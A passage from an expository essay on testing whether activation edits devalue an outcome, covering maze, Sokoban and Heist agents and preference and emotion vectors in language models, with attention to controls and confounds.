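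They then made every open square the target in turn and calculated the normalised path probability from the start to that square. They removed the cheese from these mazes to reduce the variance. On 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Editing a set of seven channels, each at +2.3, gave an average between those two.

These averages include squares that the mouse would have passed anyway on its way to the top right, so they need to be compared with the unedited network's scores. Mini and colleagues show those scores as a heatmap, with high values concentrated around the usual route. Editing one channel extends the area of high values, and editing eleven extends it further.

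### What moving the real cheese shows

As a benchmark, Mini and colleagues put real cheese on each square and left the network unedited. This drew the mouse to more of the maze than either edit did, although they show the result only as a heatmap and give no average. They conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they had not found.

Moving the cheese changes the picture, and so changes every part of the network that carries the cheese's location, while the edit changes only eleven channels. If no other part of the network carried the location, a good enough edit should work as well as moving the cheese.

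Part of the gap could come from the edit imitating the cheese crudely, rather than from missing channels. Real cheese produces a peak with slightly negative values around it, and its effect can differ from channel to channel, while the edit puts the same number into one cell of each channel. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could fill the eleven channels with values from a run with cheese at the intended place and calculate the same path probability. If real cheese still did better, the remaining gap would be much stronger evidence that the network also stores the location elsewhere.

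The benchmark also gives a fairer way to score an edit:

share of the cheese's effect = (edited − unedited) / (real cheese − unedited)

If the path probability to some square is 0.40 in the unedited network, 0.60 with the edit and 0.70 with real cheese there, the edit produces two thirds of the increase that the cheese does.

Unedited copies of the cheese's location matter more for devaluation than for retargeting. The heatmap experiments had no cheese in the maze, so the other channels had no competing location to encode. In a devaluation experiment the cheese is still there, and any copy the experimenter misses can still draw the mouse to it. A strong false signal in channel 55 can outweigh the remaining copies, but zeroing that channel does nothing to counter them.

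### Why distant targets are harder to reach

The mouse usually travels from the bottom left to the top right, and retargeting works less well the further a target is from that route. Over the first 100 mazes, with the seven-channel edit, the average path probability falls from roughly 0.9 for targets on the route to below 0.3 for targets about 25 steps away. It is still higher than in the unedited network at every distance.

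Some of this decline would occur even if the edit worked equally well everywhere. A target d steps off the usual route shares its first t − d moves with that route, and the mouse would probably make those moves anyway. The last d moves go against its attraction to the corner. If the mouse makes each shared move with probability p and each of the others with probability q, the score is

P = p^((t − d)/t) · q^(d/t)

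With p = 0.95, q = 0.5 and a path of 20 moves, the score is 0.95 for a target on the route, 0.69 for a target 10 steps away from the route and 0.50 for a target 20 steps away. The score falls with distance because more of the path depends on the edit, which is no weaker in distant places.

A score below 0.3 also implies that q is low. The easy moves at the start of the path raise the score, so the typical move in the side branch must be even less likely than the score suggests. Here the mouse usually heads for the corner instead. Real cheese also attracts the mouse less when it is far from the corner, so the decline partly reflects the mouse's preferences rather than a fault in the edit. Maze size also complicates the comparison, because only large mazes have squares 25 steps off the route, and retargeting is generally less successful in large mazes.

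In a devaluation test, failure to send the mouse somewhere remote is therefore weak evidence against the edited representation. A fair test would use places where real cheese reliably attracts the unedited mouse.

### What retargeting adds to a devaluation test

Retargeting shows that the edited channels can guide a sequence of moves and that the network can still navigate while the edit is active. If devaluing the cheese then made the mouse wander aimlessly, the experimenter would have reason to suspect that particular edit, since a different edit to the same channels left navigation intact. Retargeting also allows a more specific prediction than devaluation, because a retargeted mouse should go to one particular square, while a mouse that has lost interest in the cheese could reasonably do several things.

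Retargeting can't replace devaluation, because it changes the target's apparent location but not its attraction. If an experimenter moves a rat's food to another corner of the cage and the rat follows, the experimenter learns that the rat responds to where the food is. A rat with a fixed habit of approaching that food would follow it too. Retargeting also adds a signal, whereas devaluation requires removing or weakening one.

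### A network with a readable plan

An experimenter has to reconstruct the maze network's route one move at a time, but some networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, represent much of their route before they act on it. In each level, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares and can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that one such network has a plan that influences its behaviour and predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead.

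*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* located this plan in the channels that represent which way the boxes and the agent will go. Other channels, closer to the output, hold only the next move. The researchers edited each group of channels to make the network take a different move from the one it had chosen, and measured the success rate over 10,000 moves:

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
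| Next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Planned box movements | 86.3% |
| Planned agent movements | 53.2% |

The last figure is low partly because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included all moves.

The ranking illustrates why a single changed move is weak evidence. The edits nearest the output are the most successful, but they reveal the least about the network's goal. Overwriting the next move leaves the stored plan intact, so the network should return to its old route on the following move if it still can.

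### Forcing the longer route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test on another network with the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never" if the agent wouldn't step there again. Another probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square. Each probe learns one vector per answer, and adding that vector to a square's activations changes the agent's plan for that square.

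They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. The intact agent took the short option. The edit had two parts:

1. Add the "never" vector to the squares on the short route, at every step.
2. Add the vector for the right direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent or the box has passed it.

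An edit counted as successful only if the agent went the long way and still solved the level. For comparison, Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment with vectors of similar size from probes with random weights. They used five trained and five random probes at each of the network's three layers. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation:

| Layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
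|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors did much better, but the random ones succeeded surprisingly often, probably because they were applied in the same places as the real edits, where even a meaningless disturbance could divert the agent from the short route. Their success rates also varied widely. In layer 3, the average was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of the five random vectors worked in more than half of the levels. An experimenter who tried only one random vector could easily have picked that one, or one that did nothing. A devaluation test therefore needs several random control edits, applied at the same squares as the real edit.

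Bush and colleagues gave a direction to only the first square of the long route, so the network supplied the rest itself. In the examples they show, the plan they decoded after four steps had also switched to the long route. This coherence is slightly less impressive than it looks, because marking the short route "never" left the agent with few alternatives. When they omitted that part of the edit, the success rate fell much further for the agent's path than for the box's route. They suggest that the network plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes more by extending directions. A weak edit barely changed the plan, and a very strong one reduced the success rate, probably by pushing activations outside their normal range.

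Another experiment makes general damage an unlikely explanation. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels where a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box straight onto that target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to push the box out of the way first. The unedited agent solved none of these levels unless it had extra steps to compute before moving. Adding the right direction at the corridor entrance, at the box's square or at both let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Damage might make a network take a longer route by accident, but it is unlikely to help it solve puzzles that were too hard for it before. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path worked well, but editing the box's route did no better than a random edit.

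### Editing a plan and editing an outcome

Bush and colleagues' edits changed the agent's route but not the targets. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still put every box on a target, so the outcome was as attractive as before. This is like blocking one arm of a maze so that a rat takes another route to the same food.

| What the experimenter edits | What should change | What should stay the same |
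|---|---|---|
| The next move | One move | The plan and the target |
| The planned squares | The route | The target |
| The outcome's apparent location | The route and where it ends | The outcome's attraction |
| The outcome's worth | Which outcome the agent pursues | The information about where each outcome is |

In a devaluation, the experimenter changes only the outcome, and the network has to compute the new route itself. Editing the plan directly skips that computation. It can show that the plan controls the moves, but not that the plan depends on what the targets are currently worth, because a network that always connects boxes to targets could produce the same plan.

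### What weakening one goal should do

The Sokoban network is a promising subject for a devaluation test because *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how the plan forms in enough detail to predict the result. Paths grow from the boxes and the targets until they meet, and when two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Suppose a box has target A six squares away and target B eight squares away, in opposite directions. In a simplified version of the process, each path grows by one square per step of computation. The two ends of the route to A meet after three steps and those of the route to B after four, so the route to A wins. Now suppose an edit weakens A so much that no path grows back from it. The path from the box needs six steps to reach A by itself, but the route to B is complete after four. The box should go to B. More generally, with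 distances L_A and L_B, the route to B should win when

L_B / 2 < L_A

So B can win even if it is almost twice as far away as A. Real paths also differ in strength, and turns weaken them, so the threshold would not be this exact. But there is evidence that the competition works roughly this way. The researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each had two squares missing, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

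If the prediction is right, the whole planned route should change before the agent pushes anything. The path channels should contain a connected route from the box to B, with little or nothing leading to A. If the first push changed but the path channels still contained the route to A, that would count against the edit.

The target channels complicate this prediction because they help to stop a path as well as start it. Without a negative signal at the target, a path would continue past it. Weakening A could therefore produce a plan that pushes the box across A and beyond it, as though A were plain floor. That would suggest that the edit had hidden the target instead of lowering its value.

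Information about the targets also enters by more than one route. The first part of the network processes the picture and sends the result to all three layers on every pass, so editing only the target channels would leave another source unchanged. Editing that first part would affect every route, but it only multiplies and adds, so halving a target's contribution there is exactly equivalent to showing the network a picture in which the target's colour is halfway to that of the floor. This again makes the target harder to detect without changing its worth. The network may not represent the worth of individual targets at all, since a box earned the same reward on any of them during training.

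A late edit might also leave the old plan in place. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a level, which opened a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept its old plan. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching. The experimenter should therefore apply the edit from the first step.

The level also needs one more target than boxes. With four of each, devaluing one target leaves the agent no sensible alternative for one of the boxes. The network never saw a level with a spare target in training, but it does form connected plans in levels with five or six boxes and an equal number of targets, so it can cope with some unfamiliar layouts.

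No one appears to have published this test. In the closest result from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, ablating a channel that partly marks targets changed 18 of 20 levels. But the ablation affected every target at once, and the channel also carries information about the boxes and the agent's future positions, so the result can't show what would happen if a single target were devalued.

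## Checking that the edit targets one outcome: the key-collecting agent

If an agent stops pursuing an outcome after an edit, the edit may have acted on that outcome or on whatever happened to be in that location. The maze and Sokoban networks are poorly suited to distinguishing these possibilities, because the maze contains only cheese and the Sokoban targets are all alike. With an agent that collects keys and a gem, the experimenter can move four different objects around. Experiments on one such agent show how easily an edit to a location can be mistaken for one that devalues an outcome.

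### Three keys and a gem

Heist is another Procgen game, in which an agent steals a gem from a maze. *EnvGen* (2024) describes the full version, where the gem lies behind three layers of coloured locks. The agent has to open the locks in a fixed order, each with a key of the same colour, and scores only by stealing the gem. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) notes that the colours of the walls and background can change from level to level. A network therefore has to recognise the keys against varying surroundings.

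A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, trained a network on Heist to find out how it chooses between several targets. The network has 5 convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze network. After about 800 million training steps, it had mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99. Levels contained up to three keys, which the agent always had to collect in the order blue, green, red before it could reach the gem.

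The Cape Town researchers then built a maze with four arms and one object in each arm. It had no locks, so the keys were now useless and the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. This is a good baseline for a devaluation test because the preference has plenty of room to fall and the agent has three other objects to choose from.

### The same channels for all four objects

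In the maze network, Mini and colleagues found channels that tracked the cheese. The Cape Town researchers looked for similar channels for each key and the gem, using a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. They let the agent walk through the maze once. At every step they gave the network four versions of the picture, identical except that the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem, and averaged each channel over all its cells.

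The researchers conclude that the same channels serve all four objects and that the level of activation indicates which one the agent is currently pursuing. In the channels that differed most between objects, the average activations for the four objects rose and fell together during the walk but stayed at different levels. The correlation between them averaged 0.956 in a layer called conv3a and 0.931 in a later layer, conv4a.

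The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The four pictures at each step had the same walls and agent position, so a channel that mostly tracked the agent would produce four nearly parallel lines whatever the object was. The differences in height between the lines are more informative, but because the maze contained only one object, they could reflect the object's appearance rather than its status as the current target.

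Probes have a similar problem. Linear probes identified the current target with 96.6% accuracy from layer conv2a and 99.3% from conv3a. In ordinary levels, however, the remaining objects determine the next target, so if the blue key is still there, it comes next. A probe trained on such levels could score well by detecting which keys are present, even if nothing in the network marked one of them as the current target.

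The researchers also checked whether separate signals for each object were hidden in mixtures of channels. They trained five sparse autoencoders on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When the network ran on the reconstructed activations, it achieved 99.6% of its original score for conv4a and 102% for conv3a. Like the channels, the features responded to several objects at different levels. This makes hidden object-specific signals less likely, although another decomposition method might still find some.

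The objects share channels in later layers but not in the earliest one, conv1a. There, five channels each identified the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, another five did so for the red key, and three did so for the gem. The network apparently detects the objects separately and then combines the results.

In a devaluation test, an experimenter can't simply switch off the blue-key channels in a later layer, because those channels also carry information about the other three objects. The maze network's cheese channels may likewise track whatever the mouse is seeking, rather than cheese in particular.

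### Shifting a whole layer

If the level of activation marks the current target, changing the level should change the target. The researchers tested this by adding the same number b to every activation in a layer:

h ← h + b

They tried many values of b in the four-armed maze. These are some of the results:

| Layer | Shift b | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
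| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

The agent more often collected nothing when the shifts were extreme, but otherwise it could still navigate. Shifting conv1a worked best for sending the agent to the gem, succeeding 50% of the time, compared with 3% for conv4a. Yet a probe on all of conv1a identified the current target only 20% of the time, so probe accuracy was again a poor predictor of where an edit would work.

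The edit adds the same number everywhere and doesn't single out the blue key, and the researchers found the effective values by trial and error. The shift of +4.8 still looks like a textbook devaluation of the blue key, since the agent abandons its favourite and goes competently to the next object in its usual order. Steering towards or away from a particular object, the closest equivalent of the cheese vector, gave much less precise control.

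According to the researchers, activations are strongly negative early in a level and rise as the agent collects objects, so raising them would imitate a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This explains the switch to green, but not why lowering the activations in conv4a sends the agent to the red key, which normally comes after the green one. The researchers are uncertain about this and suggest that the signal may somehow wrap around.

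A uniform shift could also change the direction of travel without changing the target. Suppose a later layer scores each move by adding up the activations hᵢ, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. The shift changes the score to

Σ wᵢ(hᵢ + b) = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b · Σ wᵢ

The last term is the same in every maze but can differ between moves, because each move has its own weights. If it is largest for "up", the edit pushes the agent upwards. The researchers varied each object's position within its arm, but they mention swapping objects between arms only in the next experiment. If the green key was always in the same arm in this experiment, the 94% could partly reflect a push towards that arm.

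### Setting three arms to zero

To find out why the activations rise, the researchers tracked individual channels through whole game levels. In channel 18 of conv4a, negative values covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around it jumped to nearly zero. Over one game level, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

They call this spatial gating and tested it by setting activations to zero in chosen regions of the four-armed maze:

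h(c, x, y) ← 0 for every location (x, y) in the region

Here c is the channel. The edit didn't change the walls in the picture, so the agent could still walk anywhere. In one example, the unedited agent goes to the blue key. When three arms are set to zero, the edited agent goes to the green key in the remaining arm. The edited agent went to an unedited region in 100% of trials.

The researchers describe negative values both as suppressing future objectives and as marking regions worth visiting. The result fits the second description much better, because the agent avoided the arms where negative values were set to zero. If negative values held the agent back, the edit should have drawn it into those arms.

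A researcher who stopped here could easily report a successful devaluation. The edit removed information, as a devaluation test requires. Every time, the agent gave up its favourite object and went to a sensible alternative without retraining. On this reading, the edit had devalued the blue key, the red key and the gem, and the agent had chosen the only object that still had value.

### What happened when the objects changed places

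The researchers then shuffled the objects between the arms and repeated the edit. The agent avoided the edited region whichever object was there. The edit had made the region itself less attractive, and the blue key had lost its attraction only because it was there.

A simpler version with one edited arm shows why the first arrangement couldn't reveal this. Suppose the agent always goes for the blue key first and the green key second, and an experimenter edits the left arm:

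| Arrangement | If the edit devalues the blue key | If the edit suppresses the left arm |
|---|---|---|
| Blue key left, green key at the top | Goes to the top for green | Goes to the top for green |
| Green key left, blue key at the top | Goes left for green | Goes to the top for blue |

In the first arrangement, both explanations predict that the agent will move to the same object. More trials wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would a control edit in random directions, because the original edit does have a specific effect. The explanations predict opposite paths only when the keys change places.

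An experimenter can make the same mistake with a rat. A rat that gets a shock in the left arm of a maze may avoid that arm whether it contains sugar or grain. If the sugar were always on the left, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the rat was avoiding the sugar or the place.

Shuffling is most informative when the blue key is in the edited arm. The unedited agent hardly ever goes to the gem first, so if the edited agent avoids an edited arm containing the gem, that alone is weak evidence that the edit had an effect. But a visit to the gem is striking when it is in the only unedited arm, because the agent has to pass up all three keys.

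The researchers next looked for the smallest set of channels that would produce the effect. They used backward elimination, which starts with all the channels and removes those that aren't needed. Thirteen of the 32 channels were enough to keep the agent out of an edited region every time, wherever the objects were. Removing a single channel from this set lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Other sets might work equally well, since backward elimination finds only one set that can't be reduced further. Most of the results also come from one saved version of the network. The gating pattern appears in other versions, but the details of individual channels drift during training, so the same thirteen may not work in all of them.

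Moving the edit along with the blue key would not support the devaluation claim. The agent would avoid the blue key in every arm, but that specificity would come from the experimenter, who looks up where the key is and edits that place. The same procedure applied to the green key's location would make the agent avoid the green key. Similarly, an experimenter who put an electrified grid under the sugar each time the sugar moved could not conclude from the rat's avoidance that it had lost its taste for sugar.

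The experiment also doesn't show whether later layers treat an edited arm as finished, with its object gone, or as impassable. The edit may have the first effect because a region where the agent has already collected everything naturally has values close to zero. To tell which, an experimenter could zero the near half of an arm and leave the half with the blue key unedited. The agent should walk through the near half to reach the key if that half registers as finished, and go elsewhere if it registers as impassable.

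### Edits outside the normal range

The Cape Town researchers also tried a much smaller edit, in a maze where a fork led to all four objects. They set one channel at one location to a chosen value and recorded where the agent went. Different ranges of values in the same channel sent it to different objects, which seems to support the idea that the activation level identifies the target.

However, most of the successful values were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so the later layers' response to them may be an accident of the weights. The researchers acknowledge this, and describe these experiments as exploring the structure in the weights, not reproducing the network's normal behaviour.

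Shifting a whole layer by 4.8 is a large change, even though a single channel's average rises by 11.8 over a level, because the shift applies to every activation at once, including those that normally stay near zero. In a layer with 2,000 activations, the shift's length would be 4.8 × √2000, or about 215, the same as changing a single activation by 215.

Setting a region to zero is better evidence than a uniform shift because the network itself produces values near zero wherever the agent has finished, so later layers have had to respond to such values throughout training. The researchers also used unedited runs to work out what the edit would mean before making it, so they could predict that the agent would avoid the region. They couldn't predict which uniform shift would lead to which object.

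Even so, normal values can form an unnatural combination, as they can in resampling. In an ordinary level, when the activations for an arm are near zero, no object is left there, but in the edited network the earlier layers still detect a key in that arm. If the experimenter edits only thirteen channels, the other nineteen may also contain information about the key.

An unnatural edit can still be informative if its effect is reliable. After the edit, the agent goes to the green key first, even though training always put the blue key before it, so the order isn't fixed in the part of the network that finds routes. The result also shows that the agent can still navigate when its choice of target changes. Both conclusions hold even if the edit bypasses the pathway the network normally uses to select a target. A claim about why the unedited agent chooses the blue key requires the edit to use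 that pathway, and the researchers say they can't be certain it does.

A more natural version of the shift would use the network's own activations from later in a level. The experimenter would take a maze with all four objects, remove only the blue key, keep the agent on the same square and copy the resulting conv4a activations into the original run. This would hide the blue key rather than devalue it, but it would show whether a change that the network normally produces in this layer is enough to send the agent to its next target, the green key.

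### Moving, swapping and editing each object

An experimenter who wants to claim that an edit targets one outcome should move that outcome, swap it with the others and then edit each of the others in turn. The results fit in a grid with a row for each object and a column for each arm. For object o in arm x, the entry is the drop in the probability that the agent goes there first:

Δ(o, x) = p(o, x) − p′(o, x)

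As before, p′ is the probability with the edit in place. An edit that devalues the blue key should produce large drops across the blue key's row, in all four arms, while one that suppresses the left arm should produce them down the left arm's column, for all four objects. If every object always stays in its own arm, the experimenter sees only four of the sixteen entries, one from each row and each column. The only visible drop is then in the entry shared by the blue key's row and the left arm's column, so the two edits look identical.

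Four objects can occupy four arms in 24 ways, few enough to test them all. The edit must stay the same in every arrangement, regardless of where the key is.

Some rows need a different set of objects. With the blue key present, the agent goes to the green key first in at most 7% of trials, so no edit can lower that figure by much. The experimenter should test an edit aimed at the green key with the blue key left out, after checking that the intact agent goes to the green key in that setup.

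Leaving out the blue key also exposes a mistake that shuffling would not. If shared channels mark the current target, an edit to them might suppress whichever object comes first in the agent's order. With all four objects present, this would make the agent avoid the blue key in every arm and go for the green key, as if the edit had devalued the blue key. Without the blue key, the same edit would make the agent skip the green key for the red one, whereas an edit specific to the blue key should have no effect.

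The blue-key detectors in conv1a are the most obvious place to try such an edit, because they respond to one object before the network combines the signals. Weakening all five might well produce drops only across the blue key's row, but probably by making the key harder to detect. The experimenter would still have to show that the edited network represented the key's location.

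## Lowering an option's valuation inside a language model

Most of the maze edits changed where an outcome seemed to be or whether the network could detect it, and none clearly changed how much the outcome was worth. A language model handles options that differ widely in appeal, often within a single prompt. If it represents how favourable each option is, an experimenter can lower that represented value while leaving the option's description in the prompt. This is closer to what illness does to a rat, which loses its taste for sugar but still knows what sugar is and which lever brings it.

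### Finding a preference vector

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive representations, such as ice cream being cold, from evaluative ones, such as ice cream being good. Accurate prediction can't show which kind a probe has found, because if a model likes maths problems, a probe that only recognises maths will predict its choices well. Gilg and colleagues therefore require that an evaluative representation predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, change when the model's evaluation of the same task changes, and alter the model's choices when edited.

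They began by measuring preferences in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model. They showed it two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, including everyday requests, maths problems and harmful requests, and it chose which one to complete. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task with a Thurstonian model, which treats a task's appeal as varying somewhat from one comparison to the next:

P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

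Here μ is a task's average appeal, σ is how much that appeal varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They then trained a linear probe to predict μ from the activations x at the token that ends the user's message:

predicted μ = w · x + b

The weights w form the "preference vector." The probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at r = 0.87 on new tasks and r = 0.83 on topics left out of the training data. A similar probe trained on a separate model that represents the content of texts did worse on both.

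For the second requirement, the researchers kept the task fixed and changed the character the model was playing. They wrote a benign counterpart for each of 500 harmful requests and measured the probe's score after a reply that complied. By default, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the benign ones. With a prompt to play a cruel character, the harmful versions scored 1.15 higher. The text-content probe's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't change sign. The reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank without reversing.

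A subtler test changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a particular subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons between the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50. A probe that detected only the task's content couldn't do this, because the task was the same in both versions.

### Lowering one task and raising another

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector affects choice by adding a multiple of it to the layer 23 activations for one task's text and subtracting the same multiple from the other's. They expressed the strength c as a fraction of the average length of that layer's activations. Across 150 pairs of tasks, each shown in both orders, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

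They chose the layer using 50 other pairs, but 38 of the 150 pairs included a task from that earlier set. They also settled on the range of strengths after seeing the results. This makes the results at the ends of the range look a little better than they should, but it could hardly produce a swing from almost never to almost always.

Devaluation corresponds to a simpler edit that lowers one task's valuation and leaves the other's alone. Steering a single task produced about half the swing, 0.50 on average. When both tasks were benign, nearly all of that swing came from lowering the valuation. A strong enough negative edit made the model reject the task every time, while a positive edit made the model only slightly more likely to choose it.

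Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most benign tasks about as highly as it can. Suppose later layers can't register a rating above 10, and two tasks have ratings of 9 and 9.5. Raising the first by 5 takes it only to 10, which is 0.5 above the second, but lowering it by 5 takes it to 4, which is 5.5 below. A similar ceiling might explain why adding the cheese vector had no effect in the maze.

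Consistent with this explanation, raising works better on tasks that start with a low rating. When a pair included a harmful task, raising and lowering had similar effects. For the cruel character, which dislikes ordinary tasks, raising one of two benign tasks increased how often the model chose it from about 50% to more than 70%.

The edit worked best between layers 17 and 26, although the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations of the token that ends the user's message into the original run. Copying them at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed the choice more than half the time, whereas single-layer patches in the grid world changed nothing. Copying them at layers up to 24 had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to evaluate each task at that task's own tokens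 first, then gather the result at the end of the message a few layers later.

### The same vector in other personas

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on the model's default persona, a helpful assistant, but it also worked for six others, including a mathematician and a slacker. The cruel character's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (r = −0.15), yet when the same probe was applied to the cruel character's activations, its predictions correlated positively with that character's own utilities (r = 0.24). This correlation is weak, but a probe that only encoded a fixed list of the assistant's likes would have produced a negative one. Steering both tasks moved the choice probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average across the six personas.

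The cruel character chose whichever task's valuation the experimenters had raised, even when that task was benign. If the vector instead made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, raising the valuation of either task should have pushed the character towards the harmful one.

The assistant's probe no longer predicted a sadistic persona's preferences when the persona was trained into the weights of Qwen-3.5-122B instead of described in a prompt (r = −0.10). An experimenter should therefore refit the vector after any training that changes what the model prefers.

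### Steering without dependence

In the removal test, by contrast, 98–99% of the model's choices stayed the same after Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector's direction from every token. This held even at layer 23, where steering works best. Deleting random directions left only 75–96% unchanged. Deleting the preference direction should leave all tasks equal along it, so if the model's choices depended on this direction alone, they should have become close to random.

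Gilg and colleagues favour the simplest explanation, that many directions carry information about the tasks' appeal, so the model can choose without this one. They also consider that removing a single direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to have an effect, but that fits poorly with the larger effect of random deletions. On either account, lowering the vector is enough to change the model's choice, even though the model can normally choose without it.

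Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, found the same split in a task with moves. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, navigated a text maze in which a wind would carry it to a square worth either +15 or −15 points. In some runs, a message announced the destination three steps ahead. They identified a direction in the model's activations that separated good outcomes from bad, then shifted the activations along it by as much as a bad announcement normally does. This changed 3.8% of moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions and about 41% for a real bad announcement. Removing the direction reduced the difference in behaviour between good and bad announcements only from 0.313 to 0.303.

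Reinforcement learning in mazes increased the model's dependence on such directions. Removing them at three layers cut the difference between good and bad announcements by 2% before training and by 19% after. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a network trained to earn outcomes may be a better subject for devaluation than an off-the-shelf chatbot.

Steering may also fail in models where the probe works well. The probe predicted utilities even better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma. But at a strength of 0.05, the swing from steering was at most 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. At the most responsive layer, the swing never exceeded 0.17, even at strengths up to 2.0. Gilg and colleagues tried only ten pairs there, and suspect that simple steering is less effective because the model sends each token through only some of its parts.

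### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using vectors for emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations for its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

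They then wrote 64 activities and asked the model which activity it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They summarised the answers as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players from wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583. The more strongly an activity's text activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its rating tended to be (r = 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74.

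The researchers steered the text of 32 activities with each of 35 emotion vectors and left the other 32 activities alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely tracked the correlation measured beforehand (r = 0.85).

On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated d points above its rival should win this share of comparisons:

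win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two activities start level and only one rating changes, a gain of 212 points gives a win rate of 77% and a loss of 303 gives 15%. But Elo points gained by one competitor normally come from another. The 64 published ratings average exactly 1500, as they would in such a system. If the team calculated the new ratings the same way, the unsteered half must have moved equally far in the opposite direction, which doubles the gap between the halves:

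| Vector | Change in steered half | Win rate if the rival's rating stays fixed | Win rate against a typical unsteered rival that started level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful | +212 | 77% | 92% |
| Hostile | −303 | 15% | 3% |

These figures are the share of comparisons an option won against many others. The team recorded only which answer was more probable in each comparison, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

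### Did the model still understand the options?

An appendix to the same study examines whether steering changed the model's understanding of what the activities were. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe an activity while they steered the activity's text at strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 times the average length of the activations. With the "blissful" vector at 0.3, the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". It still identified the activity but evaluated it very differently. Devaluation needs the same pattern in the opposite direction, with the evaluation lowered and the identification unchanged.

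At a strength of 0.5, the model wrote about spreading happiness and creating wonderful memories and did not mention fraud. With the "hostile" vector at 0.5, the model responded to a request to describe explaining science with a string of insults and nothing about science. The main experiment used the same strength, so the changes of 212 and −303 may partly reflect the model losing information about what the options were.

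The close match between correlation and effect makes general damage an unlikely explanation, because damage should have moved the ratings in the same direction whichever emotion the team used. But the match doesn't show that the model still recognised the activities. An option would also win more often if the edit replaced its content with something vaguely pleasant. A better test would repeat the experiment at a strength of 0.3 and ask the model to identify each activity under the same edit. In Gemma, a strength of only 0.06 was enough for the preference vector, though the two models may tolerate steering differently.

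It is also unclear whose valuation the vectors represent, because the team found that the model uses the same emotion vectors for itself, for users and for characters in stories. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that experiments like this one don't adequately separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements and role-play. A devaluation test only needs to show that the model's choices depend on how it currently rates the outcome, not that anything feels unpleasant to it.

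### A replication with the opposite sign

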